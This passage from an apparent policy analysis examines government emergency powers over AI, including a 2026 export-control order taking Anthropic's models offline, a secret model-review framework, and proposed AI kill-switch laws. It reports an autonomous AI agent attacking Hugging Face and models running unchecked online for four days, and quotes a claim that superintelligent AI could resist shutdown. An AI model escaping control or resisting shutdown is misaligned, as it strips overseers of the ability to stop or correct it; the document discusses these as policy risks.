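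But the 1977 emergency law has some limits that the ordinary 2018 Act lacks. It requires a declared emergency, and it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers. The 2018 Act has no such bar, although Commerce's regulations exempt some widely published software. The Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the general laws on public comment and court review. Commerce might therefore have found it harder to act against Anthropic under the emergency law than under the ordinary one.

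### A voluntary review or a license?

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-5.6, but released it only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

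In early August, the administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. It was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. The center accepts that another administration might also have restricted Anthropic's models. Its main worry is secrecy. Officials could, for example, give one political party early access to a new model, or hold up a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The center does not claim that either has happened.

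Kessler's testimony supports the charge that the review amounts to licensing. When a member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Companies therefore take a risk if they decline the review. The bureau would also be repurposing a power over exports to make American companies join a domestic program that the president had called voluntary.

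The current arrangement gives officials much of a licensing agency's power without the published standards, written reasons and right to appeal that a real licensing law would normally give a developer. But one withdrawal and one delay are weak evidence of a permanent system. OpenAI waited only 12 days, and a company might choose a staged release anyway to catch problems early.

### What declaring an emergency would do

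On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders gave a speech calling AI a national emergency. The speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. No vote followed it (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). Sanders wants Congress to pass a bill he wrote with Representative Greg Casar. It would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards are in place (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). The bill has been in a Senate committee since September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

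Sanders used the language of emergency, but he was asking for legislation, which Congress could debate for as long as it chose. A formal emergency declaration would not have given him what he wanted, because the 1977 law covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest and offers little basis for stopping American companies from training models at home. In August 2023, President Biden declared a national emergency partly over AI, citing the threat from progress in AI and other technologies by countries such as China. The declaration let the Treasury restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies.

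Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency exists. The Iraq vote of 2002 is a good reason to take this warning seriously. But some AI harms might spread too fast to stop once they begin, and a government that waited for proof of them would act too late. Stricter rules on declaring emergencies also would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted against it under ordinary statutes.

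### Did the measures work, end and keep to their purpose?

Several answers are still provisional, because the courts have not finished with the supply chain label and the review framework is secret.

| Measure | Did it achieve its aim? | Has it ended? | Did officials repurpose or abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 | Unknown, because the government published little | Yes, in January 2025 | A new use of an industrial law, with no known abuse |
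| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, February 2026 | No, Anthropic refused | Yes, the Pentagon did not carry it out | It would have stretched a production law to cover a dispute over terms of use |
| Supply chain label, 2026 | It removed Claude from military work, but any gain in security is unproven | Only in part | One court found unlawful retaliation and another did not |
| License requirement, June 2026 | It led to stronger safeguards, but the harm prevented is unknown | Yes, after 18 days, though Commerce can reimpose it | Disputed |
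| Unpublished review framework, August 2026 | Too early to tell | No known end date | Too early to tell |

Of these measures, the June letter is the strongest argument for acting quickly. Anthropic improved its safeguards in 18 days, while a public rulemaking would have taken months. But the fair comparison is with giving the company a few days' notice. It might have built the same safeguard in that time without cutting off everyone's access to the models. Many of the people who lost access were using the models to find and fix security flaws.

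Whether a few days' notice would have worked depends on what happened before 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Sacks says officials had already asked Anthropic to act and it refused. The four House members asked Commerce when it made that request and how long Anthropic had to answer before the letter arrived. If Anthropic had several days and did nothing, the government had good reason to stop waiting, but if the company had only a few hours, officials had barely tried asking before they sent the letter.

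## Where does AI resemble these emergencies, and where does it differ?

The June 2026 export-control letter showed that a government can take an AI model offline within hours. How often governments should do this depends partly on how closely AI resembles the emergencies in which acting quickly helped.

| | War | Terrorism | Bank panic | COVID-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger visible? | Yes | After an attack | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
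| Is there a natural end? | Yes | No | Yes | Roughly | For an incident, but not for the technology |
| Can governments reverse the measure? | Controls yes, internment no | Often slowly | Only in part | Mostly | A halted training run can resume |
| Can anyone measure success? | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Yes, for vaccines | Only for some incidents |
| Who holds the information? | Government | Government | Banks | Mostly public | Companies |
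| How long may a useful response take? | Months | Days to months | Days | Days to weeks | Minutes to years |

Everyone knew within hours that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, but an AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary outage or a human hacker. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model OpenAI had not released, and that the attack began during an internal test of hacking ability. The models operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. A minister with emergency powers could have done little in those four days without knowing whose models they were.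 Because an AI emergency can be hard to recognize, monitoring and reporting duties are more urgent than shutdown powers, and a legislature can create those duties by ordinary law.

An AI incident ends when someone shuts the system down, but AI itself will have no end date. In this respect it resembles terrorism, and a power that lasts as long as "the danger from AI" would probably last as long as the counterterrorism powers have. This is a strong argument against broad emergency powers, but it barely applies to a power that officials can use only during a particular incident.

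The best argument for shortcuts is that governments can undo some of them. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume a halted run from the last copy, though they lose time, money and perhaps their lead over a rival. By contrast, Ireland could not take back its guarantee to bondholders, and the US government could not return the years interned families had lost. Shutting down a model that people already depend on is riskier than halting a training run. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that an order can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center, and that broader orders may cause more collateral damage.

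Engineers can check whether a rogue system has stopped, but they cannot check whether a halted training run would have produced a dangerous model. Officials who act as a precaution may therefore never learn whether they were wrong, as with the 1976 swine flu program, so someone else should review the decision early.

The case for trusting the executive in a crisis assumes that officials know more than legislators. With AI, both depend on the companies for information. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than major labs spend in a week. The closest precedent is the 2008 financial crisis, when the Treasury did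 not know which banks held the worst mortgages. Power to demand data quickly would help officials, but if they could act quickly on whatever one company reports, that company might be able to harm a competitor.

The time available to respond varies most of all. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. As Wilkinson and colleagues recount, an independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. No minister could have signed a useful order that quickly. Harms that spread in minutes therefore need automatic safeguards that engineers have installed beforehand, while a legislature has time to debate a danger that builds over a year. Emergency orders are most useful for harms that grow over hours or weeks. ControlAI, which campaigns for such powers, gives an example in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*. A developer who notices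 a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down.

### What if there is no second chance?

A strong argument for haste is that every country in these episodes survived its emergency, so the comparison can't show how much harm delay does when recovery is impossible. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) point out that governments usually adapt after a catastrophe. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after unemployment had peaked at 10%. Mark and Scher argue that a response after AI has escaped human control may come too late. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the British Parliament that superintelligent AI would be capable of "resisting attempts to shut it down", the law firm Pinsent Masons reports.

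As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 1% chance each year that AI kills everyone, that the risk is spread evenly over the year, and that halting development would remove it. If an emergency order takes one week and a new law takes ten, the nine extra weeks add about a 0.17% chance that everyone dies, or about 14 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Mistakenly halting development for a few weeks would do far less harm.

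This result depends heavily on its assumptions, however. The same arithmetic gives 8,000 expected deaths for a one-in-a-million risk, so it can make even a weak warning look compelling. It also assumes that the halt reaches the dangerous developers. When British peers called for shutdown powers in September 2026, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones described them as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available or was developed elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). That objection is weaker in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Finally, the nine-week gap exists only if the legislature has not already passed a suitable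 law. If it has, officials can act within the week and still follow ordinary procedure.

Entrenched power may also be irreversible. Hungary's rule by decree ended because voters could still remove the government, and bulk collection of American phone records ended after a contractor leaked the program. A government with sole control of very capable AI might need far fewer soldiers, officials and contractors, which would leave fewer people able to refuse an order or expose it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards for a single US-led project to build such systems. It includes an "internal coup" among the crises to plan for, because the few people overseeing the systems could gain unprecedented power.

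These two fears justify different limits. An order to stop a training run gives a government no new tool to use against its opponents, although a minister could abuse it by halting one company and sparing a friendlier one. An order to hand a model to the state, or to merge the developers into one secret project, gives the government a very powerful tool. The risk of irreversible harm is a much better argument for letting governments stop AI than for letting them take it over.

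### What writers on AI take from past disasters

Some people who work on AI risk think COVID-19 is a good model for slower AI crises. They expect its lessons to apply if the crisis unfolds over weeks or years, people can see at least part of it, and governments and the public have some role. They expect the lessons to apply poorly if an AI system escapes and becomes far more capable within hours. The pandemic also made policies possible that had been unthinkable weeks earlier, such as long stay-at-home orders, and this gave an advantage to anyone with a proposal already written. Limiting the analogy to slower crises is sensible, but it leaves open which kind of AI crisis is more likely.

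Wilkinson and colleagues argue from past disasters that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2008 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. COVID-19 did enormous harm but produced little lasting cooperation, which they blame on disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and a World Health Organization with no enforcement power. They think reform is most likely when the major powers suffer alike, the cause is clear, and institutions with technical staff already exist.

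The report examines only three cases in detail, chosen for variety, so it can't show how often disasters lead to reform. It also deliberately leaves good governance undefined and acknowledges that crises have not reliably produced it. The Patriot Act followed a disaster too, and parts of it have lasted. But readers can accept the report's practical advice to prepare for a crisis without expecting one to improve AI policy.

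### Planning before the emergency

That advice includes emergency powers that take effect automatically when events meet conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Writing the conditions is the hard part. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that current American proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

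The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, addresses part of this. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that ignored an order could pay up to $20 million a day. But according to Roll Call, the bill leaves a cybersecurity agency to decide which companies, models and incidents the law would cover.

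Planners can work out who should decide in a disaster without agreeing on how likely it is. This suits AI well because experts disagree so widely about the odds. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) takes the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners would work out who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would be in charge, whom it should consult, and what legal powers it would need. China has taken a similarly practical approach. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the standards committee TC260 has adopted for AI the four phases that the country already uses for natural disasters and epidemics: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

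Governments can also draft the measures themselves in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an American proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. It was fully drafted years before countries were ready to agree on it in 2016, and having the text ready sped up the agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends crisis plans as detailed as the old American plan for nuclear war, covering events such as a pause in training or the theft of a model's weights.

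Some existing emergency rules also need clarifying. Thirty-five US state constitutions contain provisions, based on a Cold War template, for keeping the government running after a disaster. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) notes that legislatures have rarely used these provisions and courts have not settled what events trigger them. Frazier favors clarifying how far these powers extend, and for how long, before an emergency occurs.

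Licensing goes furthest because it makes the quick decision part of ordinary procedure. Under the scheme that Mark and Scher examine, a developer would need government approval to train or release certain models. US free speech law may require such a system to have clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June letter gave Anthropic little of this protection.

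A licensing agency could still be slow. In the United States, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60, and White House review of the final rule another 90. Together these steps could take 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from White House review. That would also be a shortcut, but legislators would have chosen it openly and in advance. Even then, the agency might rely on the companies' expertise and end up protecting the largest of them.

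### A one-page bill and five additions

A government that feared an imminent disaster could introduce a one-page bill. The bill would let a minister order anyone to stop a large AI training run immediately if the minister considered this necessary for public safety. The minister could act within minutes, but could also use the power for almost any reason and for as long as the government liked.

Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, a 2026 amendment to a British cybersecurity bill, would let ministers take powers to shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ControlAI says it worked with Sobel on the amendment and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

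Parliament could begin by adding a defined trigger. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a model had escaped its developer's control, or that tests had shown it could cause mass deaths. This would avoid the failure of 1942, when the order behind the internment of Japanese Americans required no evidence. Gathering evidence might delay action by a few hours. More seriously, the definition may miss the real danger. Sobel's trigger applies only if an AI system has already helped to compromise a computer network and is available to many people in Britain or to essential services. It would probably not cover an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

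Each order would also lapse after 14 days unless Parliament voted to extend it, and the minister could not issue a new order on the same facts. Hungary's law of March 2020 had no end date, and Wisconsin's governor evaded a 60-day limit by declaring new emergencies. The drawback is that engineers may need more than two weeks to understand what a model can do, while its developer waits for the order to lapse. Expiry dates have also worked poorly when legislators didn't know how officials had used the power, so this addition depends on the next one.

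Under outside review, a judge with independent technical advisers would see the evidence and hear the company within three days, while the order stayed in force. Judges approved both the internment and the phone records program without hearing the full case against them. Review after the fact does not delay the order, but it takes officials and engineers away from the emergency and exposes secrets to more people, and the judge might lift an order that was needed. Sobel's amendment would require ministers to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order. It expressly mentions a right to go to the High Court only for cases where officials step in to enforce the rules.

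A bar on other uses would mean the order and any information obtained through it could be used only to address the danger the minister had named. The bar is meant to prevent cases like the border expulsions that continued long after their health purpose had faded. But it would rule out useful improvisation, such as Britain's freeze of Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law. It would also be hard to enforce, because a minister who wants to punish a critic will say the order is about safety.

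The last addition is a duty to replace the bill with a full law. The power would expire after a year, and ministers would have to publish a draft replacement within three months and consult on it. Britain did much the same with its bank rescue powers in 2008, whereas it kept renewing its 1974 terrorism law for 25 years. The bill can't guarantee that legislators will pass a replacement, so a deadlock could leave the country without the power while the danger continued. Legislators would also have only a year to write lasting rules for a technology that changes in months.

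Of the five additions, only the trigger slows the first order. The other four restrict what the minister can do afterwards, so someone who wants a halt within a day could accept all five. None of them would correct a mistake in the original page. For example, a power over training runs might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test.
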